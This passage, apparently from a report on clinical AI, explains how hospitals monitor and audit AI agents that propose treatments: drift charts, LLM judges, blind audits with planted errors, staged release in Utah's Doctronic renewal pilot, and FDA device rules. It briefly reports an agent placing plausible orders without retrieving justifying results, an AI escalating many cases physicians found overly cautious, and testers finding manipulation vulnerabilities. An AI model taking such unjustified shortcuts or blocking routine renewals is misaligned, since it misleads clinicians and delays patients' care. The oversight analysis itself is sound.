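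FDA researchers found the same trade-off for daily performance scores. In *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2024) simulated a fall in a score from 0.86 to 0.83. Their most sensitive setting detected the fall after 26.5 days on average and gave a false alarm about every 404 days. The least sensitive setting took 424 days to detect it, but gave a false alarm about every 62,500 days.

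Detection was much faster in their experiment with real mammograms. They ran an AI model on 100 cancer-free exams a day, then applied a filter to the images. The filter raised the model's specificity from 83.7% to 87.6%, and the chart detected the change in about four days, with a false alarm about every 990 days. The change was larger than the usual day-to-day variation, whereas the simulated fall was smaller. An unexplained improvement in specificity also deserves investigation, since it may come with a loss of sensitivity.

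A hospital can use software to work out the threshold. Prathapan has presented AIM-CU, an FDA tool that estimates the detection delay for a given acceptable rate of false alarms. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) describes a method for a fixed number of cases. A computer simulates many series of that length at the normal error rate and records the highest score in each. If the hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, it chooses the threshold that only 5% of the series exceed.

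The chart can also allow for difficult cases. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the agent gets 30% of proposals wrong for children who need several drugs but only 2% for simple cases. An error in a complicated case should then count for less. If p is the normal risk of error for a case and R is the increase in odds that the hospital wants to detect, Hubig and colleagues use

w = ln(R / (1 − p + R × p)) after an error

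w = ln(1 / (1 − p + R × p)) after a correct proposal

For a doubling of the odds (R = 2), an error adds 0.43 in the complicated case and 0.67 in the simple one. A correct proposal subtracts 0.26 in the complicated case and 0.02 in the simple one. This adjustment prevents an alarm when the clinic merely starts to see harder cases, but it depends on good estimates of p.

### Choosing the baseline

The normal error rate has to come from the hospital's own patients. The published figures in Mass General Brigham's *Autonomous AI Agents Developed to Detect Early Signs of Cognitive Decline*, for example, would make a misleading baseline. The paper describes five agents that read ordinary clinic notes and identify patients who may have cognitive impairment. One agent classifies the notes, and the others analyze its mistakes and rewrite its instructions. The study used more than 3,300 notes from 200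 patients.

The system's sensitivity was 91% in testing with similar numbers of positive and negative cases, but 62% in testing at a real-world prevalence of 33%, where specificity was 98%. CLAI's *Building a Digital Clinical Team* (2026), by the group that developed the system, attributes the fall to a "prevalence shift".

Prevalence alone can't explain it, because

sensitivity = (impaired patients the system flags) / (all impaired patients)

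Adding unimpaired patients to the test changes neither number. As with the bleeding detector, the share of flags that are correct depends on prevalence. It is about 94% when a third of patients are impaired and about 78% when a tenth are.

HealthDay's *AI Model Can Screen for Cognitive Impairment From Clinical Notes* (2026) points to a better explanation. The agents refined their instructions on the balanced set, and the researchers then tested them on an independent one. The 91% therefore comes from cases the system had already learned from, which TechTarget's *How a multi-agent AI system can help identify cognitive decline* calls training data. The same applies to CLAI's comparison with expert-written instructions, which the agents beat on the refinement set with an F1 score of 0.93 to 0.87.

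The new cases may also have been harder. The system had trouble when a cognitive problem appeared only in a list of diagnoses, with no description in the notes, and it failed to recognize some clinical signs. Researchers would have to test the final instructions on new cases with the same mix of notes as the balanced set to separate the effect of harder cases from overfitting.

Some of the apparent misses may have been errors in the reference answers. An independent expert reviewed the disagreements and judged the system's reasoning appropriate in 44% of the cases first counted as misses. If all of those patients should have counted as unimpaired, sensitivity would rise from 62% to about 74%, which is still well below 91%. The review was biased in the system's favor because the expert re-examined only disagreements, so cases where the system and the first reviewers made the same mistake still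 counted as successes.

A hospital that expected 91% would wrongly conclude in its first months that the system had deteriorated. It could avoid this by first running the system silently on its own patients and having specialists judge a sample. Prathapan and colleagues note that CUSUM also needs such an initial period of stable performance.

### When the right answer is late or missing

A treatment's outcome may take months to appear. A patient who has one seizure every two months could go six weeks without one whether or not a new drug works. Stroke researchers usually measure recovery after three months. Some patients move away or never report their seizures. Reporting adds further delay. In the German hospital quality program that Hubig and colleagues studied, up to a year and a half could pass between an event and any intervention.

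The plan for the epilepsy agent uses a specialist's judgment of a sample of proposals because it arrives within days. But like MANANA's results, this judgment measures agreement with a doctor, not whether the patient improves.

Another possibility is an automated judge, a language model that reviews another system's output after the fact. Duke used GPT-4.1 in this role for Scout. It split each of 70 outputs into separate claims, compared every claim with the patient's record, and marked those the record did not support. It found at least one problem in 23 outputs.

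Gao and colleagues then checked the judge's work by hand on the outputs for five patients, which contained 187 claims. The judge had flagged 17, but the record supported 11 of them; the judge had either missed the evidence or rejected an accurate paraphrase. Two of the remaining six were also true but lacked a proper citation. The other problems included outdated information that a later note contradicted, the same kind of error as last year's anticoagulant entry in the stroke example.

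All 170 claims that the judge accepted were correct, but the sample contained only six unsupported claims. A judge that missed a quarter of errors would still catch all six about 18% of the time.

False flags also make a decline harder to detect. Here the judge flagged 9.1% of claims, although only 3.2% were unsupported. If the number of unsupported claims doubled and the false flags stayed the same, the flagged share would rise only to 12.3%, an increase of about a third. An update to the judge could also change the number of flags while the agent stayed the same. So a hospital that tracks these flags should have specialists recheck a sample of the judge's decisions, including claims it accepted.

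The easiest substitute for the right answer to collect is the clinician's response, since the software already records whether clinicians accept or reject each proposal. More rejections may indicate a problem, but fewer rejections may mean either that the agent has improved or that clinicians have stopped checking.

### When treatment changes the outcome

Even a complete set of outcomes can be misleading when doctors act on a prediction and so prevent the predicted outcome. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) analyzes this case.

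Suppose an agent correctly estimates that each of 100 patients has a 40% chance of another seizure on their current dose. Their neurologists raise the dose, which halves the risk, and 20 patients have a seizure. The agent now appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. If neurologists later act on the agent's estimates less often, more patients will have seizures and the agent will seem to become more accurate, though it has not changed.

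Leaving out the treated patients doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining ones are mostly those the agent considered low-risk. Feng and colleagues show that a CUSUM chart can still work if it measures performance among patients with similar characteristics and one of two assumptions holds. The first, conditional exchangeability, is that treated and untreated patients with the same recorded characteristics would have had the same risk without treatment. The second allows the two groups to differ in unrecorded ways, as long as that difference stays constant over time. The hospital can't fully verify either assumption from its own records.

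Feng and colleagues also used simulations to study how trusting a model too much can delay detecting a decline in its performance. If neurologists treat nearly everyone the agent flags, few untreated patients remain on whom to test its predictions.

When an agent chooses between drugs, the effect of its choices is hard to judge because each patient takes only one regimen at a time, and nobody observes what would have happened on the alternative. Monitoring outcomes can detect that patients are doing worse than before, but attributing the decline to the agent's choices requires a comparison with similar patients treated without the agent.

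### Small caseloads and monitoring across hospitals

A chart that needs 111 cases on average to detect a doubled error rate is of little use to a clinic that judges two cases a week, because detection would take more than a year on average. Hubig and colleagues found the same problem with Bavarian hospitals. They simulated small hospitals with 7 relevant patients a year, medium ones with 42 and large ones with 105. At small hospitals, most charts raised no alarm within a year even after care had worsened. For one measure, severe stroke or death after carotid artery surgery, the calculated threshold for low-risk patients at a small hospital was zero, so the chart raised an alarm for every patient.

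Pooling results across clinics would help detect some kinds of decline. If ten clinics use the same agent and each judges two cases a week, they will have judged 111 cases in less than six weeks. A faulty update from the supplier would affect all ten and show up quickly. But if the error rate doubled from 5% to 10% at only one clinic, the pooled rate would rise to just 5.5%, and the change would probably not be noticeable on the combined chart. Each clinic therefore still needs its own checks, especially of system integrity, where faults are often local and can be detected without many cases.

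In federated monitoring, software analyzes the data inside each hospital and sends out only summaries, so hospitals can share results without sharing patient records. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested this at two National Health Service trusts in the UK. They simulated live use by running two commercial products on 898 past chest X-rays at one trust and 564 at the other. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform.

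FAMOS does not need the correct answer for each image. It looks for unusual images, tracks how often a product reports each finding after adjusting for age and sex, and measures how often readers accept the product's output. At the first trust, 78 of the 898 images were unusual, mostly because of poor positioning, implants or other visible problems. The products' results were stable for most findings, but the charts raised alarms for four, including a suspected mass in the middle of the chest. Some of these alarms may be due to chance. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the researchers charted both increases and decreases for many findings without correcting for the number of tests. With 20 charts, a hospital should expect about one false alarm even if nothing has changed.

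At the second trust, readers' agreement with the products rose over ten sessions, from about 70% to 83% according to the statistical model. Luis and colleagues raise the possibility of automation bias, but without correct answers to compare against, they can't distinguish it from justified confidence in the products. No individual reader's chart reached its alarm limit.

The researchers lost part of the results because the platform deleted its raw data after 30 days, before they had extracted the second trust's records. A hospital using a treatment agent would need to store the monitoring data at least until the outcomes are known, which in epilepsy could take a year or more.

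The study showed that the software can run in two hospitals and return summaries within seconds. It did not test pooled error counts, so it doesn't show how much sooner small neurology clinics would detect a decline by pooling theirs.

### Impact and cost

An accurate agent may still not be worth keeping, but its impact is harder to measure than its errors, and the easiest figures to collect can mislead. At Mayo, use of an algorithm that measures body composition rose suddenly because one new user was accepting its results by mistake while working with another algorithm. User ratings can also mislead when they cover few interactions. During Scout's three-month pilot, 62.5% of ratings were positive, but clinicians rated only 277 of 6,641 interactions (about 4%), and the rest could have been better or worse.

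A controlled comparison is more informative. In a randomized trial with 20 participants, Scout reduced the time to complete a task by 37.6%, and blinded physicians judged the quality no worse. An epilepsy service could introduce its agent at different times in different clinics and compare seizures, side effects and time per visit.

Monitoring can also lead a hospital to remove a system. When changes to Mayo's computer systems stopped scans from reaching an algorithm for prostate radiotherapy, staff learned that another model already did the same job, and they retired the first one.

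Few hospitals do all this. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* reports, based on interviews, that most institutions used improvised methods. One hospital informatics chief recalled that "about five years ago, we weren't monitoring anything". According to IHI, most health systems still lack the staff and money for comprehensive monitoring. Keyes and colleagues also list cost among the obstacles to their framework.

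Much of the cost is staff time, which is needed for as long as the system runs. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* gives the example of weekly reviews at UW Health. It warns that hospitals may treat such work as ordinary IT overhead without checking whether anyone has time for it. For the epilepsy agent, a specialist judging ten cases a week at 15 minutes each would spend 2.5 hours a week, or about 125 hours over 50 weeks, not counting any time for the data scientist or IT staff.

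The service might already be doing some of this work. In the earlier workload example, neurologists reviewed one in ten unblocked proposals the next day, or about 36 a week, and about 4.5% of those proposals were wrong. If they recorded a verdict on each, the service could add them to the CUSUM chart with almost no extra effort. At a threshold of 3, the average delay in detecting a 10% error rate would then fall from 11 weeks to about three.

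## Auditing the gates and deciding when to relax or tighten them

The next-day reviews in the epilepsy service cover proposals that the gate has already passed, so they test the gate as well as the agent. A hospital needs this test because the share of proposals the gate blocks is the easiest figure to collect but doesn't show whether the gate works. A low block rate may mean that the agent rarely makes mistakes or that the gate misses most of them.

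Suppose two hospitals each run 1,000 proposals through a gate.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong and blocked | 16 | 16 |
| Correct but blocked | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong but passed | 4 | 84 |

Both gates block 2% of proposals, with a block precision of 80%. Auditors who reviewed every blocked case would find no difference between the hospitals, although 21 times as many wrong proposals get through at Hospital B. All the missed errors are among the 980 proposals each gate passed, so the auditors have to look there too.

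### What the log has to contain

An auditor who opens a case weeks later has to reconstruct what the agent and the gate had to work with at the time. Records change, and a note that someone added on Tuesday can make a sound proposal from Monday look careless. The log therefore has to keep a copy of everything the agent read, or a reference to a fixed version of it. For the woman in the stroke example, the log might look like this, with invented details:

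| Entry | Example | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed identity and the time of each step | Wristband scan at 10:31, proposal at 10:44 | Whether it was the right patient, and how much delay the gate added |
| Versions of the agent, its instructions, the rules, the LLM checker and the guideline | Agent 4.2, rule set 17, 2026 guideline | Whether an update introduced the fault |
| Sources read, as they stood then | Both notes about the anticoagulant | Whether the agent missed a source or misread it |
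| The proposal and every revision | Alteplase 61.2 mg, submitted twice | What the agent changed after a block |
| The result of every rule, and the reason for any block | "Active anticoagulant" | Whether the rule was wrong or its data were |
| The clinician's decision and reason | Override: drug stopped last year | Who corrected the error, and on what grounds |
| Treatment given and outcome | Alteplase at 10:58, no bleeding, recovery at three months | Whether the patient came to harm |

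The list of sources should come from the software that handles the agent's requests, because an agent can place a plausible order without retrieving the result that would justify it, as happened in Ghafouri's tests. The log also has to include cases where nothing happened, or auditors can't draw a random sample. In *Agentic AI in medicine*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) mapped 557 studies of medical agents and found that the studies assessed the traceability of evidence less consistently than task performance.

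### Reviewing passed and blocked cases

Errors are most likely to go unnoticed when clinicians stop reviewing every case. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, discuss software that would report normal X-rays without a radiologist. Radiology departments usually check quality by auditing discrepancies between reports, which is impossible if no radiologist has read the image. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays the software called normal. They don't expect adverse event reports to be enough, because staff report so few problems with medical devices.

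For a treatment gate, a blind review could work like this:

1. Software draws a random sample of passed cases and mixes it with the blocked ones.
2. A specialist reads each record as it stood at the time and writes down a decision.
3. The specialist then sees the agent's proposal and judges whether it was acceptable, without knowing what the gate did.
4. A second specialist does the same, and a third settles any disagreement.

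The gate in the earlier example blocked 105 of 1,000 proposals. The auditors review all 105 and find that 60 were wrong. They also review 200 of the 895 passed proposals and find nine wrong, or 4.5%, which suggests about 40 among all 895. The gate therefore caught about 60% of the wrong proposals. But nine errors in 200 cases are compatible with a true error rate from 2.1% to 8.4%, so the gate could have caught between 44% and 76%.

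At 15 minutes a case, the 305 reviews would take each specialist about 76 hours. A service might do this once a year and rely on its next-day reviews in between.

Reviewing the blocked cases shows which rules stop good proposals and how long patients waited as a result. In the radiology experiment, about two in three blocks stopped good proposals.

A simple random sample may include few of the patients for whom the agent works worst. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI*, Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that helps choose antidepressants, using 500 conversations with simulated patients. The chatbot matched what patients told it to the right medical term 81.9% of the time when they had proficient health literacy, but 47.6% of the time when their health literacy was limited. Auditors can sample extra cases from such a group,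 as long as they weight the results by the group's real share of patients when they calculate the overall error rate.

### Planting errors

Severe errors may be too rare to turn up in a sample of 200. Auditors can instead copy past cases, change one fact in each, and run the copies through the gate on a test system whose orders cannot reach a patient. They know the right answer in advance because they created the error.

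An audit's result depends on which errors the auditors plant. Suppose a gate stops 96% of wrong doses but only 40% of proposals based on an outdated note. In an audit with equal numbers of both, the gate would catch 68% of errors. If nine in ten of the agent's real errors come from outdated notes and the rest are wrong doses, the gate catches only about 46% of them. Auditors should therefore report the catch rate for each type of error separately.

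Subtle errors are harder to create deliberately than wrong doses. Shawon and colleagues replaced medical terms in simulated patients' profiles with similar terms that mean something different, such as "prediabetes" for "diabetes". Their software searched medical vocabularies for the 20 closest terms, shuffled them, removed those that were only broader or narrower versions of the original, and took the first suitable one. For a stroke gate, the same method might replace "ischemic stroke" with "transient ischemic attack".

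They planted these errors because the simulated patients stated almost everything correctly, so two raters could have agreed nearly perfectly by labeling every statement accurate. A gate audit has the same problem when 98% of proposals are correct.

Planted errors can also test whether the clinicians who approve proposals are still alert. In an epilepsy clinic, the software could show a wrong proposal and withdraw it as soon as the neurologist responds. In a stroke emergency, even this brief test would waste time, so it should be done in a training session instead.

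### How far reviewers agree

An audit is only as good as the judgments behind it. Researchers often measure agreement between two raters with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

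In the patient-simulation study, the raters were a registered nurse and a person with a psychology degree. Their agreement (κ) was 0.73 across 1,786 medical statements but fell to 0.30 on the 292 statements with a planted change. Agreement between the human labels and a model judge, Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 0.78 to 0.24.

These low values don't mean that the raters missed most of the planted errors. The study's scores for each label imply that both raters called about 195 of the 292 changes inaccurate, both accepted about 28, and they disagreed on about 69. They therefore agreed 76.4% of the time. But each rater called almost four in five changes inaccurate, so chance alone would have produced 66.3% agreement, and

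κ = (0.764 − 0.663) / (1 − 0.663) = 0.30

Simple agreement fell much less than κ did, from about 93% on the full set to 76% on the planted changes.

Even so, each rater accepted about one planted change in five, and both accepted about one in ten. Some of those judgments may be defensible, because a patient's everyday words can fit both the original term and its replacement. Shawon and colleagues still see a limit on what monitoring can detect. The study had only two raters, neither a physician, and they compared statements with a patient profile instead of judging treatments. Neurologists might do better in their own field, but Shahrizaila and Brinkmann (2026) note in *From promise to practice* that agreement varies among clinicians who read EEGs.

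For an auditor, this means that the ground truth has errors of its own. If a share e of passed proposals is wrong, a reviewer recognizes a share c of those, and the reviewer also objects to a share g of the correct ones, then

reported error rate = e × c + (1 − e) × g

Suppose 4.5% of proposals are wrong (e), and the reviewer catches 79% of those errors (c) but also flags 3% of correct proposals as wrong (g). The reviewer would report an error rate of 6.4%, and almost half of the reported errors would be correct proposals. The blind review includes a second specialist for this reason, and the audit report should state how often the two disagreed.

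Shawon and colleagues consider a model judge suitable for large-scale screening, with people reviewing the edge cases. But the judge has to identify those cases first, and its labels matched the human labels on only about 77% of the planted changes.

### How much a run of clean cases proves

Suppose auditors review 250 passed cases and find no errors at all. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)²⁵⁰. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. For n cases,

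(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 250 cases the bound is 1.2%, so the gate could still be letting through up to 12 errors in every 1,000 proposals. The bound is higher if the auditors find one or two errors.

| Cases reviewed | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
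| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

An error rate of 1.2% might be acceptable for a choice between two suitable seizure drugs. For thrombolysis, a hospital might want to be confident that fewer than one approved proposal in 1,000 leads to a severe brain hemorrhage in a patient who should not have had the drug. Reaching that confidence takes 3,000 cases without such a hemorrhage. A stroke center where the agent handles 200 possible thrombolysis cases a year (an invented figure) would need 15 years to collect them.

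Counting hemorrhages alone is a poor test of a gate, because some patients bleed even after correct treatment. If 3% normally bleed and a faulty gate raised this to 4% (both figures are hypothetical), the hospital would need about 2,500 treated patients for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Auditors learn more quickly by judging whether each proposal was right, since most wrong proposals don't end in a hemorrhage.

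The bound also requires independent cases, so repeat visits by the same child count for less here too. Each clean case counts only for the software version that was running at the time, so if the supplier updates the LLM checker every month, no version will reach 3,000.

### Replaying old cases after an update

A hospital can recover part of that evidence by running old cases through the new version before it goes live. The test has to use each record as it stood at the time of the original decision, because later notes may reveal how the case ended.

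An update can seriously change which cases a gate blocks while barely changing the total. Suppose the old version blocked 105 of 1,000 cases and the new one blocks 108. The new version might have blocked nine cases that the old one passed, and passed six that the old one blocked. If specialists find that five of those six were real errors, the hospital should reject the update even though the gate now blocks more cases. A language model can also give different answers to the same question, so staff should run the old version twice on the same cases to learn how many decisions change without an update.

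*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review from another specialty, recommends treating every model update as a formal change. The hospital would set the validation criteria beforehand, document who approved the update, and remain able to suspend the system or return to the previous version.

### Twelve deployments with no reported oversight

It is hard to establish how many hospitals do any of this. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 26, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. In the headline and opening, Yesil goes further than this finding and claims that human oversight vanishes once the software goes live.

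The finding doesn't support that claim. Researchers describing a new system often focus on how they built it and how accurate it was, and they may publish before much monitoring has happened. A hospital could have a monthly review that never appears in the paper. Mayo Clinic's yearly reviews with the users of its radiology algorithms show that oversight continues in at least some places. To find out what the 12 hospitals did, someone would have to ask them or inspect their logs.

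Yesil doesn't name the review or its authors, so readers can't trace the claim to its primary study or check which systems it covered and what counted as "formal". Twelve hospitals is also a small sample. Even if they were chosen at random and none had any oversight, the exact version of the formula above would give an upper limit of 22% for the share of all deployments with oversight.

### Releasing an agent in stages

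A hospital can supervise an agent less as evidence accumulates that it performs well. The American Medical Association adopted this principle in October 2026 in a non-binding framework for AI agents. Under the framework, an agent should earn clinical authority through evidence, and oversight can change with its performance (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*).

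Release would start with silent running, in which the agent and the gate work on live cases but the treating clinicians don't see the output. This reveals missing data and provides a baseline error rate, but it can't show how clinicians will respond to the agent's proposals. The hospital has to decide in advance what to do if the agent detects a dangerous mistake by a clinician.

In the next stage, full review, a clinician approves every proposal before it takes effect. In the last stage, sampled review, low-risk proposals take effect immediately and clinicians check a random share of them afterwards. The limits below are examples for an agent that renews antiseizure drugs.

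| Stage | Evidence needed to move on | Reasons to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | 300 cases judged by specialists with no severe error (upper bound 1%) | None |
| Full review | 1,000 more with no severe error past the gate (upper bound 0.3%), and at least 95% of planted severe errors blocked | An identity failure, or a severe error past the gate |
| Sampled review | None, but a random 10% of renewals continue to get a review | A severe error, a drift alarm, or an update that fails the replay |

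Nobody has established the right limits. According to *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, researchers still need to work out which measurements should trigger action and how to audit a system when outcomes are late or scarce.

Tightening a gate should require much less evidence than relaxing it. After one severe error, the hospital can restore full review the same day, though this takes some specialist hours. Returning to sampled review should require a new run of clean cases. For thrombolysis, the 15-year calculation suggests that a single hospital should stay at full review. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* similarly supports auditing administrative tasks afterwards and placing stronger controls on treatment beforehand.

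The hospital can adjust individual rules in the same way. If a rule seems to block too many good proposals, staff can let it run without blocking anything for a few months while clinicians review every proposal it would have stopped. Before adding a rule, staff can apply it to past cases and count the correct proposals it would block. A rule that has never blocked anything may still be useful, since a check for a rare drug allergy might prevent one death in five years. Staff can test whether such a rule still works by planting errors it should catch.

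### Utah's prescription renewals

The best-documented staged release comes from outside neurology. *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, January 2026) announces a pilot in which the telehealth company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. The approved drugs include donepezil for Alzheimer's disease, ropinirole for Parkinson's disease and the anticoagulant apixaban. The system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

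The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets the rules for prescription renewals by Doctronic's AI. The patient first proves their identity and photographs the medication label. The software compares the names and searches a prescription database for a more recent prescription. If it finds a different dose, the case goes to a physician. Otherwise the AI asks about side effects, other drugs and recent illnesses, then approves the renewal or escalates it. Doctronic must log every decision point and report to the state each month.

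Human review decreases in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month and analyze the escalated cases every quarter.

The agreement lists benchmarks, such as the AI's approval rate and its agreement with physicians, but sets no pass marks. The number of patients therefore determines when review decreases, although the state can end the agreement at any time.

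As calculated above, the error rate could still be 1.2% after 250 patients without an error. The evidence on any one drug would be even weaker. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports 191 drugs, an average of 1.3 patients per drug. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a stricter rule, under which physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drugs, but the signed agreement sets the number at 250 patients.

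About three months into the pilot, during its first phase, Utah published an update in its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and clinicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers had found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate manipulation by users. A licensed practitioner still had to authorize every prescription, so the lack of reported serious incidents is evidence about the AI and the reviewer together.

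TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's five-month figures. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of these escalations too cautious.

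Because physicians looked at both groups, these percentages show how well the AI's decision to escalate works as a gate. Out of 100 requests:

| | Physician saw a reason to escalate | Physician saw no reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI escalated | 19.3 | 8.7 |
| AI recommended renewal | 6.5 | 65.5 |

Of every 100 requests, 25.8 needed a physician, and the AI escalated 19.3 of those, or about 75%. Nobody could have calculated this share if the state had published only the escalated cases. The 6.5 missed cases would not necessarily have harmed anyone, since the physician may have wanted a test that turned out normal. But if the rates stayed the same in the second phase and each of the 1,000 patients made one request, about 65 renewals would reach a pharmacy before a physician asked for more information.

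Doctronic's proposal had cited a company study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Renewing a prescription is a different task, so the pilot needed its own baseline, and the lower agreement in the pilot doesn't prove that the system got worse.

The physicians based their judgments on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a drug and the AI didn't find it, the reviewer could make the same mistake, and the audit would count the case as agreement. Access to the patient's ordinary medical record would help. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require it. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledges that 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board had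 by then written to the state with their concerns. They asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment.

The third phase would detect rare errors slowly. As an invented example, if the system renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% are seriously wrong, a 5% sample of 50 renewals has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten errors. A 10% sample has about a 65% chance. Doctronic also plans to have a language model review every conversation, which could find obvious errors sooner, though it may miss subtle ones, as happened in the patient-simulation study.

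*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Utah was running similar pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI by October 2026. Each of these systems needs its own count of reviewed cases, because a clean record for Doctronic's AI is no evidence of another company's error rate.

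## What regulators and hospitals require

Utah set the terms of its renewal pilot in an agreement with one company, but most hospitals that buy a neurological agent will have to work under general medical device rules. In the United States, these rules treat an agent that proposes thrombolysis very differently from one that proposes an antiseizure drug in a clinic.

### When decision support is a medical device in the United States

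In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. That statute is binding. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29, explains how the agency reads the statute. It is guidance, so a company may take another approach that satisfies the law. Software stays outside the device rules only if it meets all four criteria:

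1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
2. It works with medical information, such as notes, test results and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's judgment without replacing or directing it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The table applies the criteria to the two products.

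| Criterion | Agent proposing thrombolysis | Agent proposing an antiseizure drug in a clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2: information, not images or signals | Meets them if it reads the radiologist's report, fails if it reads the CT scan | Meets them if it reads the neurologist's EEG report, fails if it reads the EEG recording |
| 3: supports judgment | Fails, because "give alteplase" is a specific directive | Meets it with a list of suitable drugs, usually fails with a single drug |
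| 4: basis open to review | Fails, because the decision is urgent | Meets it if the agent discloses its inputs, sources, testing and missing data |
| Likely status | Medical device | Outside the device rules, if the company designs it that way |

Software that advises on thrombolysis is fairly certain to count as a device because the guidance lists almost the same case as an example of one. In that example, software uses a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke patient's head CT to identify whether to start a specific drug.

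The closest example for the antiseizure drug is software that drafts a treatment plan, including medication, for a patient with cognitive impairment. It gives a single plan, so it fails criterion 3. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate, the software meets the other criteria, and a professional reviews and finalizes the plan. This exception does not apply if the software also analyzes PET scans.

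Epilepsy often has several suitable drugs, so an agent that names only one may not qualify for this exception. A ranked list is safer, and MANANA's three regimens would count as one. An agent that prescribed its first choice without review would fail criterion 3 because it would replace the clinician's judgment. The exception doesn't cover the thrombolysis agent either, even for a patient who clearly needs the drug, because the agent still fails criterion 4.

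### Urgent decisions and the basis for a recommendation

The FDA treats urgent decisions differently because of automation bias. Faruq and Deoras explain in their slides on the guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that over-reliance increases when a user has no time to consider other information. The 2026 guidance moved urgency from criterion 3 to criterion 4. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the overall approach stayed the same, and the agency still hasn't defined "time critical".

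In the FDA's examples, predicting a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours fails criterion 4, while estimating the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant does not. An agent that proposes drugs for status epilepticus is therefore almost certainly a device. The status of an agent that adjusts a hospital patient's antiseizure drugs the same day is less clear, and its developer would do well to ask the FDA.

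Software can still be a medical device even when the clinician has time to review its recommendation. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the software, and that its output show the relevant facts about the patient and any missing data. In one example, software trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The decision is not urgent, but the software is still a device because the clinician can't tell which information it used, whether the test cases resembled her patients, or what drove the recommendation.

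An agent built on a commercial language model could easily have the same problem. The structured form described earlier, with a source for each fact, would supply the part of the explanation about the patient. The developer would still have to describe the testing, and the model's vendor may not disclose enough about its training data.

So a company can keep an antiseizure agent outside the device rules by making it list options and explain them well. This incentive is reasonable, but the FDA then doesn't review the agent before sale, and the hospital has to find its errors. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, describes most generative AI tools in medicine as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

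Different rules apply if a drug company distributes the agent. Legal 500's *FDA Finalizes Guidance On Prescription Drug Use-related Software* (2026) describes guidance from October 2026 under which output about the company's own drugs counts as prescription drug labeling, whether or not the software is a device. A maker of levetiracetam that offered neurologists an agent for choosing seizure drugs would generally have to submit promotional output to the FDA when that output was first released. The guidance usually wouldn't cover an independent developer's agent.

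### Proposals for generative AI

The FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with some AI component by September 2026, but none that used generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. A thrombolysis agent built on a language model would therefore have no authorized generative AI device as a precedent.

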